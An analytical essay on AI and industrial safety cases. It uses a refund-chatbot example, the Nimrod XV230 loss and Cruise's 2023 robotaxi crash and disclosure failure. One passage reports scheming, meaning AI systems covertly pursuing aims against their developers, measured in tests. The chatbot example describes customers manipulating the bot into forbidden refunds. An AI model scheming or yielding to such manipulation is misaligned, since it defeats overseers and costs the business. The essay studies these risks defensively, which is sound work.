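# What safety cases for AI systems can and cannot deliver

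## What a safety case is and what is claimed for it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes it, usually before a major decision such as starting up a reactor or releasing a product. Reviewers look for flaws in it, and a board, a regulator or a military commander then decides whether to go ahead. The British nuclear industry adopted the practice in the 1960s. In the 2020s it spread to the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time.

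Many definitions of a safety case come from one in a British defence standard, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) repeats for the ministry's project teams. That definition requires an argument, clear and convincing to its readers, that a system is safe for "a given application in a given environment". A safety case can therefore cover an aircraft or a language model only for a certain job under certain conditions.

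### The parts, in one small example

Suppose an online shop wants its customer-service chatbot to issue refunds without staff approval. The only harm at stake is financial, so the arithmetic is easy.

The shop begins with a top-level claim, which is the statement the whole safety case has to establish. Its claim is that customers who cheat will get no more than $1,000 a month out of the chatbot on the shop's own website. Three sub-claims support it, each with its own evidence.

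- The chatbot cannot pay out more than $100 in one refund. Evidence: a test of the payment software, which enforces the limit whatever the chatbot writes.
- The chatbot refunds only orders that belong to the signed-in customer. Evidence: a test of the log-in check.
- Customers can seldom talk the chatbot into a refund that the shop's policy forbids. Evidence: hired testers tried 2,000 times and succeeded six times, a rate of 0.3%.

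The argument is the reasoning that connects these sub-claims to the top-level claim, and here it converts the testers' success rate of six in 2,000 into an expected monthly loss. The shop expects 20,000 refund requests a month and assumes that at most 2% of them, or 400, come from cheats. If cheats succeed as often as the testers did, about 1.2 of the 400 requests will succeed, costing the shop about $120. For the loss to reach $1,000, cheats would have to succeed 2.5% of the time, roughly eight times as often as the testers.

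The calculation assumes, among other things, that the 2% figure is right and that the model answering customers is the same version the testers attacked. These assumptions, together with the permitted use and the safeguards, are the validity conditions of the safety case, and the shop's claim applies only when they hold.

A good reviewer will now look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that, if true, would undermine a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. For example, a cheat who finds a wording that works may post it on a forum, and if it is then used 400 times in a month, the shop loses $40,000. The shop must either answer this doubt, perhaps with an alarm that goes off when a day's refunds are far above normal, or record it as open.

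A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), an influential early account, presumes that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. It adds that evidence rarely proves a claim outright, but gives reasons to believe it that a defeater can override.

### How it differs from a framework, a system card and a checklist

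AI companies already publish many safety documents, any of which is easy to mistake for a safety case. A safety framework is a company's plan for handling risk across all its frontier models. It covers which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do when a model has them. A system card is the report released with one model, describing that model's tests and safeguards. A compliance checklist records that people carried out certain steps.

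At the shop, the framework might require hired testers to test every chatbot with access to money. The system card would give the result, six successes in 2,000 attempts, and the checklist would have a tick beside "testing". All three could be accurate while the chatbot lost the shop a lot of money, because none of them includes a reason why six in 2,000 is good enough. Buhl and colleagues treat that explanation as the defining feature of a safety case, which must be an argument about outcomes as well as the steps taken. A company that bases its safety case on its framework must therefore also defend the framework, including its thresholds.

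In practice, the distinction between system cards and safety cases is not sharp. Buhl and colleagues think system cards arguably already contain the argument that the model is too weak to do serious harm. Writing that argument out as a safety case would expose it to challenge.

### From reactors to language models

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the change as part of a turn away from detailed rules. Regulators would set goals, and the companies, which knew their own plants best, would have to show how they met them. Britain's offshore oil and gas industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and its railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham crash. The Ministry of Defence came to require a safety case for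 all the equipment it buys.

Researchers extended safety cases to general-purpose AI in 2024. In March, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step framework modelled on older engineering methods. Developers first define the whole system they want to deploy, then break "won't cause a catastrophe" down into concrete outcomes to rule out. Buhl and colleagues followed with another paper in October. The same year, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body then called the AI Safety Institute, set up a programme to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed. AISI called safety cases an "important (but not the only)" part of a developer's approach and thought it was not yet possible to write full ones for much more capable models.

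Safety engineers have had reservations about AI safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, say that AI researchers adopted the name but left out much of the method. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because it passed its tests. AI safety cases have mostly focused on whether a system is safe at the moment of release. They also warn of "paper safety", where writing the document becomes a bureaucratic exercise, a problem an inquiry identified after a British Nimrod aircraft was lost in 2006.

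Even in the industries where safety cases are established, it is less certain that they work than their wide use suggests. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, not because there is conclusive evidence that they work.

### Why "acceptably safe" never meant "will not fail"

From its own figures, the shop expects about one wrongful refund a month. This is the residual risk, which remains after all safeguards are counted, and it is not a flaw in the safety case. The shop has said in advance how much of this risk it will accept.

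British safety law works the same way. The test is whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Court of Appeal explained in 1949 that the owner of a hazard must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of reducing it, and may stop only when these would be grossly out of proportion to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, gives its staff an example in *ALARP "at a glance"*. Spending £1 million to save five people from bruised knees is plainly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 is not. On the same page, HSE calls it a fallacy that a risk reduced this far will cause no accidents. It says that "ALARP does not represent zero risk" and that harm will sometimes occur.

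HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major-accident sites, describes a range of risks that people tolerate for the sake of the benefits, provided that the risks are properly assessed, kept as low as reasonably practicable and reviewed periodically. Someone must also be responsible for the risk that remains. The UK Ministry of Defence says that in defence only the "Duty Holder", the person answerable for the activity, can decide how much safety risk to tolerate.

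AI developers reason similarly, if less formally. Feakins and colleagues point to a training method that, in tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, cut scheming (an AI system covertly pursuing aims that conflict with its developers' intentions) from over 10% to under 1%. A developer that releases the model accepts the scheming that remains. Buhl and colleagues sketch a far stricter, though still nonzero, limit for catastrophes: less than one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more.

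Feakins and colleagues observe that if a release carries even a negligible chance of ending humanity, the severity looks infinite, and multiplying it by a probability gives no usable answer. They turn to ALARP (reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable") to solve this problem, but it is not clear that it does, since no precaution is grossly disproportionate to an infinite loss.

For ordinary harms, one failure does not refute a safety case. One wrongful refund is consistent with what the shop predicted, but thirty in a fortnight would not be. Because some harm will occur even when the argument is sound, the shop needs a plan for when it does. HSE likewise says that the impossibility of zero risk helps explain why risk assessments feed into contingency planning.

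### The claim about incident response

Incident response is the work an organisation does after a failure to contain it, preserve evidence, find the cause, tell those affected and correct the system. Practitioners claim that a safety case turns this work from scrambling into investigation. The slogan seems to have no original published source and should be treated as practical wisdom rather than a finding.

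*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) comes closest to a worked-out version. Ortega, of the research organisation Apollo Research, wants the law to require a "national security case" before the public release of a frontier model. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident, which the company would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours. Investigators would then ask whether the company had failed to foresee the threat, or had foreseen it and relied on a safeguard that failed. Ortega tests the scheme on an imaginary attack on an electricity grid. It works well there, but this shows only that the design is coherent.

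The slogan bundles together four claims that can come apart.

1. *People notice the failure sooner.* The measure is the time from the first harm to the first employee who knows of it. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers keep comparing a safeguard's real success rate with the rate they claimed, which ought to shorten that time. But the watching does the work here, and a safety case that nobody consults after release will not speed up anything. Ortega leaves open how companies would discover incidents in the first place.

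2. *The records that investigators need already exist.* The Ministry of Defence expects a safety case to preserve important safety information in a traceable way, partly because its staff change jobs so often. A forum post, *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, lists what a response team should secure before a favoured explanation hardens into the official one: logs, the versions of models and evaluations, the full sequence of prompts and outputs. A safety case can hold the versions and test results in advance. It cannot hold the logs of an event that has not happened yet, so someone must have switched the logging on.

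3. *Investigators can locate the failed assumption.* They succeed if they can name the claim, evidence or inference that gave way. An explicit argument makes it easier to see what a broken safeguard does to the safety of the whole, Buhl and colleagues argue. LeadDev, a trade publication for software managers, takes a gloomier view: the root cause of an AI failure is often unrecoverable, and teams should grade themselves on how fast they detected and contained it. The two views are compatible. Finding out which claim broke is a smaller job than explaining why a model did what it did.

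4. *People know in advance who decides and whom to tell.* If anyone has to ask during the incident, this part has failed. Ortega would have companies and the agency name contact points beforehand. This part owes least to the safety case as such, because a rota and a list of telephone numbers would do much of the same work.

### Tracing a failure through the refund chatbot

One Saturday evening, the shop's alarm goes off. The chatbot has issued 900 refunds that day instead of the usual 500, and nearly all the extra ones are just under $100. The employee on call turns off its ability to issue refunds, and investigators start with the list of sub-claims. No refund exceeded $100, so the limit worked. Every refund went to the customer who had placed the order, so the log-in check worked too. The remaining sub-claim is that customers can seldom persuade the chatbot to issue refunds they aren't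 owed.

The evidence for that claim is the testers' report, which names the model version they attacked. The supplier replaced that version on Thursday. When staff try the wording that Saturday's customers used on both versions, the old one refuses and the new one pays. By Sunday they have found the failed assumption, and they know to go back to the old version or test the new one properly, even though they don't know why the new one pays.

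They should also review the rest of the safety case, not only that claim. The UK Ministry of Defence wants people to question the validity of the whole safety case when new evidence undermines an argument they had accepted, and to take the system out of service if necessary. At the shop, that means rechecking every result that depended on the old model.

Sometimes every sub-claim in a safety case holds up but the reasoning that connects them is faulty, and an investigator who checks only the evidence will miss the fault. Suppose a shop limits the size of each refund and estimates its losses on the assumption that each cheat will collect only once. A cheat who splits a $2,000 order into twenty refunds of $100 can stay within the limit and still make the estimate wrong. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Knight, Greenwell and Holloway (2005) examined three industrial safety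 cases for faulty reasoning of this general sort, and they warn that it can leave a system prone to hazardous behaviour.

A safety case is harder to learn from after an incident if its argument never covered the failure. Suppose a customer tells a shop's chatbot that a portable battery has swollen and asks for a refund. The shop gives refunds when items are returned, so the chatbot correctly applies the policy and tells the customer to post the battery, which catches fire in a sorting depot. Nobody cheated, and every claim in the safety case about refunds is still true. Investigators can read every line of it and learn only that no one had thought of this danger.

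Ortega's partial remedy is to require broad claims as well as narrow ones, such as a claim that the list of risks is comprehensive. The fire would refute such a claim, and the shop would have to report it. But investigators couldn't tell from so broad a claim where to look. Ortega also admits that companies which must report every weakened claim have a reason to make as few claims as possible, and suggests that the agency review each case before release. Even a shop that had claimed its list was complete would learn about the battery from the depot, because its refund alarm only counts money.

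## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case completed as paperwork

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 exploded during a surveillance mission over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Eleven minutes after the aircraft refuelled in mid-air, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew had warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. They turned towards Kandahar and sent a Mayday. Their last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning, and shortly afterwards the pilot of a Harrier overhead reported the explosion.

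The Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet the year before the accident, at a cost of about £400,000. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister known for aviation cases, to investigate its wider causes. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that if the people responsible had drawn up the safety case with proper skill and care, they would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident.

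### The fire

The Nimrod was a military aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, and XV230 entered service in 1969. Three design decisions over twenty years created the danger. In about 1969 the manufacturer fitted a duct that carried hot air through a compartment low in the fuselage. In about 1979 it added an extra air-conditioning system that drew hot air from this duct during flight. In about 1989 it made mid-air refuelling a permanent feature. Fuel could now spill from an overflow valve during refuelling, run back along the outside of the aircraft, seep in through the joints and reach a pipe at about 400 degrees.

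Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow, and next most likely from a leaking pipe coupling. The Military Aviation Authority, the regulator Britain set up in 2010 after the review, points out in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* that an overflow would mean nothing on XV230 had broken. The valve and the duct would both have worked as designed. Testing either alone would not have revealed the danger, which came from what they did together. A safety case should have caught it because it has to cover the whole aircraft.

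### "Safe anyway"

Rules introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. By then the Nimrod had flown for about thirty years, and the people working on its safety case assumed that it was "safe anyway". They treated the job as a box-ticking exercise and wrote down what they thought they already knew.

The assumption had some basis, because thirty years without this particular fire is good evidence that it was rare. But the RAF was now using the Nimrod heavily over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and the ministry kept postponing the ageing fleet's retirement. There had also been warnings. The fleet had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and people had come to regard the leaks as normal. In November 2004, before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227, which the review says should have been a "wake up call".

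### Three organisations and one handover

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and its customer, a project team inside the ministry, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, blames all three.

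BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" (not fully dealt with) and 30% "unclassified" (with no risk rating). For many of these, it only vaguely recommended further work. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had completed the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open or unclassified. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a later speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

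Anyone who read BAE's reports properly would have discovered the gaps. The project team had given the task to a relatively junior person with little supervision, and the team did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ's representatives approved the work without reading any of the reports.

The people who flew and repaired the aircraft could not make up for this. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. Only one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton, gave full access to it.

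### Hazard H73

The safety case listed the danger that probably destroyed XV230, a fire caused by the hot duct, as Hazard H73. BAE had left it open and unclassified. The project team then rated it "tolerable", which Haddon-Cave thought it plainly was not. According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said that they had graded an explosion in that compartment "improbable". He thought they should have graded it higher, which would have led to further action.

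A fire in the compartment needed fuel and heat, and would spread unless something put it out. The Military Aviation Authority's manual describes the safety case's errors on each point.

| According to the safety case | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours. | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988. By 2006 operational aircraft had a leak every fortnight. |
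| The duct was in use only while the engines were starting. | The duct was routinely in use throughout the flight. |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside it. | The insulation had gaps, some of it was in poor condition, and parts of the ducting had none. |
| A system would detect and suppress a fire in the compartment. | The compartment had no such system. |

Each of these errors made a fire look less likely or less serious than it was. The safety case also left out the overflow route, although the RAF already knew that fuel could come out of that valve during refuelling and get back into the aircraft. A Nimrod crew could have corrected the second line of the table from memory, and a mechanic could probably have corrected the rest.

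The safety case had a limited effect, since the Nimrod had flown for decades without one and would presumably have gone on flying. But it wasted the best chance of finding the fault and, Haddon-Cave thought, gave people a false sense of security. He also blamed years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry, whose logistics branch was trying to reduce its costs by 20% in five years.

### Leveson's objection

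Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks the problem is more fundamental than careless work. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) objects to asking people to argue that their system is safe. Some evidence of safety can always be found, even for an unsafe system. People who have to show that their system is safe will look for that evidence and interpret doubtful results as signs of safety, which psychologists call confirmation bias. A regulator who reads the finished argument may then start to think the same way.

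She proposes instead that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. On the Nimrod, an engineer needed only a reassuring figure to support the claim that leaks were improbable, but would have had to trace the valves and joints and read the leak reports to find out how fuel could reach the hot duct. Haddon-Cave made much the same criticism when he called military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies.

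Leveson's theory explains part of what happened. It fits the "tolerable" rating and the errors in the table, which are all in the same direction. But BAE's analysts had found the fire hazard and listed it. They then did not finish assessing it, their managers concealed how much work remained, and the adviser approved reports it had not read. A search for dangers would not have helped either if people had treated its results this way.

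### Reform instead of abolition

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" in his 2017 speech. He recommended that the ministry stop outsourcing them and maintain one concise document for each type of aircraft throughout its life, with front-line crews and maintainers having a major role in writing it. He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that nobody would begin by assuming the aircraft was safe.

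Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry reviewed risk cases and rejected them. The current rule, the Military Aviation Authority's *RA1205 Issue 8*, still requires an "Air System Safety Case" for every aircraft on the military register. The people who write it must still argue that the aircraft is safe to operate, which is the framing Leveson objects to.

Peter Wilkinson, a consultant who had helped develop Britain's offshore safety regime after the Piper Alpha disaster, replied to Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He thinks she gives too much weight to the Nimrod. He accepts that confirmation bias is a problem and says this is why the British and Australian offshore regimes rely so heavily on a regulator to challenge each safety case. But the Nimrod project had an independent adviser whose job was to check the work. Outside review, which Google DeepMind has also tried,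 helps only if the reviewers read the document and are willing to reject it.

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, has questioned how serious the bias is. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, he asked why the engineers who certify civil aircraft do not suffer badly from it too. The question is reasonable, but he offered no evidence that they don't.

Newer methods try to make the search for danger part of the safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) asks authors to examine why a system may be unsafe as well as why it is safe. Researchers have also extended the diagrams engineers use for safety arguments so they can show objections beside the claims they challenge. This should help most when someone other than the author writes the objections, because an author who already believes the aircraft is safe can write weak ones and answer them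 all. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of confirmation bias may be impossible to produce.

### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Nobody knows, and the main attempt to find out is a pair of reports for NASA on "assurance cases", a term that covers safety cases and similar arguments about other properties, such as security. For the first, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) collected twelve examples from different industries. The second, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), drew on published literature and interviews.

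The second report identified seven claims that people make for assurance cases, including that they organise information better than conventional methods, make responsibilities clearer and offer an efficient route to certification. Only the vaguest claim, that they "are successful where suitable", could cover a reduction in accidents. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) call the overall evidence for the value of safety cases poor. They point out that the literature behind the report contains very little systematic testing and that the practitioners interviewed were describing their own work. All three researchers work on safety cases at the University of York, a centre of research on the method, so they had no obvious reason to disparage it.

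An older study has similar limits. In 2003 the consultancy Vectra reviewed the literature on how people perceived Britain's safety case regime. Wilkinson quotes Vectra as finding good support for the view that the rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some organisations had never examined their operations so systematically. Vectra also found mixed views about whether safety culture had improved, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

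Accident statistics have not settled whether safety cases improve safety. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gives no source and that North Sea data do not support her claim. But the data he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore regime started, so they cannot show whether the regime improved or worsened safety.

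Better studies would be hard to do. Major accidents are rare, and many things besides the safety case influence them. Minor injuries are more common, but Wilkinson notes that their frequency is not a guide to the risk of a disaster. Companies seldom share their safety cases, and there are no control groups. Attempts to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves have not made up for the lack of studies. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any such technique gives trustworthy results, and noted that proponents of these techniques usually offer one plausible example instead of a test.

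Weak evidence that safety cases work does not show that they fail, and Habli, Alexander and Hawkins say that most other safety activities have not been shown to work either. They think the useful question is whether the same money would improve safety more if spent elsewhere, perhaps on detailed compulsory standards. The question matters for AI because two founding papers on AI safety cases justify the idea by pointing to its use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, as Feakins and colleagues observe. That use is weak evidence that safety cases work, since the Nimrod had one too.

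### Which of the failures need an aircraft

Some of XV230's problems were matters of aircraft engineering. The insulation had deteriorated, and the design flaws had been dormant since long before anyone asked for a safety case. The people writing it had to reconstruct the reasoning behind a very old aircraft, a task Haddon-Cave compared to archaeology. A language model doesn't physically deteriorate, and its developer can write the safety case while building it.

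Similar organisational failures have occurred outside aviation. Lord Cullen heard many of the same complaints about Britain's railways at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999. One senior railway inspector told him that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective". A former inspector said that auditors followed paper trails instead of checking what happened on the ground. HSE has reviewed safety cases from many industries and found assertions in place of arguments, unidentified major hazards and poor treatment of software. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which staff spend their time arguing that a system is safe and little time making it safe.

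An AI developer could easily repeat most of the errors in the Nimrod's safety case. Its staff might treat a year without a known disaster as proof that a model is safe. They might list a misuse filter that runs in the company's chatbot but not in the version it sells to other businesses, the equivalent of the Nimrod's missing fire suppression system. They might estimate how often users get around a safeguard and never compare the estimate with the usage logs. The Nimrod's safety case took four years to write and covered an aircraft that was already decades old. An AI developer may replace its model several times in that period, so its staff would have less time to notice their errors.

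## Cruise's 2023 robotaxi crash: good records and a failed response

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan driver hit a woman in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi ran her over and stopped, then moved to the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

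The people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case worked from wrong figures, but Cruise had video from nine cameras and a detailed log of what the car's software had done. By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, yet the company did not mention it to any of its three regulators in that day's briefings.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate the response, and Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published both reports, blacking out parts of Exponent's. The lawyers interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors but no regulators. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the lawyers' report also contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at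 Carnegie Mellon University, combined the two reports into one timeline. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports put Cruise in the best possible light.

### What Cruise had said about safety

Cruise published a safety report in November 2022. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, the document described an independent safety review board and a company-wide safety management system that gave employees a way to report concerns. Neither is a safety case, and if Cruise had a full safety case, it did not make it public.

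The public evidence was mostly about mileage. IoT World Today's *GM's Cruise Reveals Its Driverless Safety Record* gives the company's count of 36 collisions in its first million driverless miles, with 94% attributed to other parties. Cruise concluded that its cars had outperformed the average human driver in San Francisco "by a large margin". But counting who caused each collision doesn't test how a car behaves after someone else causes one. The City and County of San Francisco (2023) had urged federal regulators that August to consider near misses and sudden braking as well as crashes.

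A table in Cruise's 2022 safety report, which Exponent reproduces, lists five "degraded states" and what the car should do in each. They range from a minor fault, where the car can finish its shift, to a total loss of its main driving system, where it must stop in its lane. All five are malfunctions, so none covers a person under a working car. Cruise also had internal documents justifying where a car could pull over after a collision. Exponent read them, but its discussion of them is largely blacked out in the public copy, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone at Cruise had considered a person under the car.

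### Why the car moved again

The woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, in front of the Nissan. The Cruise car's software was tracking both her and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either would get in the Cruise car's way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph.

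The pedestrian landed in front of the Cruise car 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely only if it had started braking by the time she landed. It sent the braking command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent thinks a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman objects that a collision a few feet away should have been a warning, and the car had about two seconds between that collision and her landing in its lane. Both could be right, since a computer can react faster than a person.

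There is no such dispute about what followed. Exponent says that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The car did so for these reasons:

1. After an impact, the software had to work out which side of the car had been hit, using the last tracked position of the object. The woman was so close to the bumper that the car's laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software wrongly recorded a side impact.
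2. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The side impact triggered a milder response, which was to pull over in the outermost lane.
3. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane mislabelled. The software therefore rejected the place where the car had stopped.
4. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car set off again and reached 7.7 mph.

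The software misjudged where she was. Recognising her as a person would not have helped, because the software already treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian.

Her body then interfered with the wheels until they turned at different speeds. The software that monitored the car for malfunctions treated this as a fault and stopped the car, which might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. The stop limited her injuries only by luck, because the software was designed to detect faulty equipment.

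Pulling over was supposed to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the industry standard requires only a stable stop, which need not be the safest option. Leaving the traffic lane makes sense when a car has a fault, but not when someone may be underneath it. He suggests the designers may have been responding to criticism that Cruise cars blocked streets.

A short wait could have prevented the dragging. A remote operator connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests the more cautious options of making the car wait for a remote operator's confirmation or keeping a safety driver on board.

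### The night and the next morning

The crash happened at 9:29 p.m. The remote operators were contractors in Arizona. One later recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps", and another recalled that the car was already pulling over. Koopman infers that they knew about the dragging almost immediately. The notes of their interviews support only a weaker conclusion, that they had seen enough for someone questioning them to discover the dragging. Nobody at Cruise interviewed them until 10 October.

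A bystander called the emergency services two minutes after the crash. Koopman found no sign that Cruise called them. Within 20 minutes Cruise had classified the crash as a minor collision and begun paging staff. One contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood leading to the car. At about 11:30 p.m. the company raised the crash to its most serious category and paged up to 200 more people.

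Early news reports left out the Nissan, and executives spent much of the night trying to correct them. Shortly after midnight, communications staff drafted a statement, which they believed to be true, that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after" hitting the woman. At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director who had examined the remote centre's data told colleagues that the car had moved with her underneath. The full 45-second video had been available since 2:14 a.m., but staff received no notification until 6:28, when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading.

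More than 100 people attended a 6:00 a.m. meeting where the dragging was discussed, and senior leaders discussed it again at 6:45. They decided not to correct what Cruise had told the press. One person Quinn Emanuel interviewed said the leaders thought the company would lose credibility if it edited a statement it had already agreed on.

### What Cruise told outsiders

Three agencies regulated the service. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal vehicle-safety regulator, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses paid rides.

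| 3 October | Audience | What Cruise said or showed |
|---|---|---|
| Into the afternoon | Reporters | A video that left out the dragging, and the statement that the car had stopped immediately |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA | A video that kept cutting out, with no mention of the dragging. Cruise sent the full video at 1:40 p.m. |
| 11:30 a.m. | DMV | A video, though the two sides disagree about which one, with no mention of the dragging. Cruise uploaded the full video on 13 October. |
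| About 12:30 p.m. | CPUC | A phone call with no mention of the dragging. Cruise sent the full video on 19 October. |
| 2:37 p.m. | NHTSA | A compulsory written report that omitted the dragging |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transport, police and fire officials | The full video, which played properly. Officials asked about the movement, and Cruise confirmed it. |

Staff preparing for the NHTSA meeting had called the dragging the "biggest issue candidly" and drafted an answer in case anyone asked about it. They planned to let the video "speak for itself". When the connection failed and no one asked, they did not mention the dragging. Relying on the video left it to regulators to notice the most important fact about the crash.

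DMV officials remember a video that ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff who attended remember showing the full version, but one agrees with the officials. An examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thinks Cruise probably played the full video or tried to, but considers the dispute irrelevant because staff should have explained what happened.

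The lawyers found no proof that anyone had set out to deceive regulators. They point out that it would have been odd to hide the dragging from one agency while sending the full video to another. That argument does not excuse the statement to reporters, which Cruise kept repeating for hours after its communications team knew it was false. It also does not settle whether Cruise meant its written report to mislead. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

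### Suspension, recall and closure

On 24 October the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) stopped Cruise's driverless service in the state. The department suspended Cruise's driverless testing permit the same day because the car's behaviour raised doubts about how other Cruise cars would respond to incidents involving pedestrians, and because Cruise had failed to disclose the second movement. Koopman thinks the failure to disclose was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations, but disclosing the movement would have removed only one of the DMV's two grounds.

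KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that the CPUC suspended Cruise's permit to carry the public. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles for a software update that would have kept the car still on 2 October. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company cut 24% of its staff. Cruise later paid penalties of $112,500 to the state and $1.5 million to NHTSA.

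GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition, so the crash was not the only cause of the closure. GM has since resumed work on automated driving. GM's *Building the case for AV safety* (2026) says the company now develops safety cases from early data collection to the final product.

### How the incident-response claim fares

Supporters say safety cases provide records and help people notice failures sooner, find the assumption that failed and settle in advance who does what. Cruise noticed the crash within seconds but took more than six hours to spread word that the car had dragged someone. Its staff got alerts for collisions, but not for a car that drove on after hitting someone. A safety performance indicator, a measured quantity tied to one claim in the safety case, could have covered that.

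Cruise's records of the crash were excellent. By noon on 3 October, engineers had a chart of the car's second movement, and Exponent later timed the events around the impact to a hundredth of a second. Cruise had more trouble finding out what people had seen, because it had no reliable way of getting information from its contractors to its leaders.

Investigators also found the failed assumption, using logs, video and engineering documents. Nothing in the public record shows that a safety case helped them. Quinn Emanuel and Exponent both left Cruise's wider safety processes out of their reviews, so the public record does not connect the crash to any claim in a safety case. The recall fixed the cars' wrong response to one kind of collision. Someone would have had to review the reasoning behind all their other collision responses to find out whether those rested on similar mistakes.

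Responsibilities were the weakest part. Cruise had a playbook that assigned roles in a serious incident, but one employee said that staff abandoned it as "too manually intensive". Different people attended each briefing, and some learned that the car had moved again only when they watched the video with officials. A paralegal with little supervision filed the reports with NHTSA. Before the second report was due, he asked colleagues for updates on the incident and on the woman. One replied "Unfortunately no", referring only to her medical condition, and the paralegal filed a report that again omitted the dragging.

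### Was it only bad leadership?

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. A supporter of safety cases could accept all this and reply, correctly in the case of the briefings, that no document can make executives candid. Cruise could investigate the failure within hours, but that is different from being honest about it. The staff who met NHTSA already knew about the dragging and had predicted the question, so a better argument about the car's safety would not have given them any information they needed.

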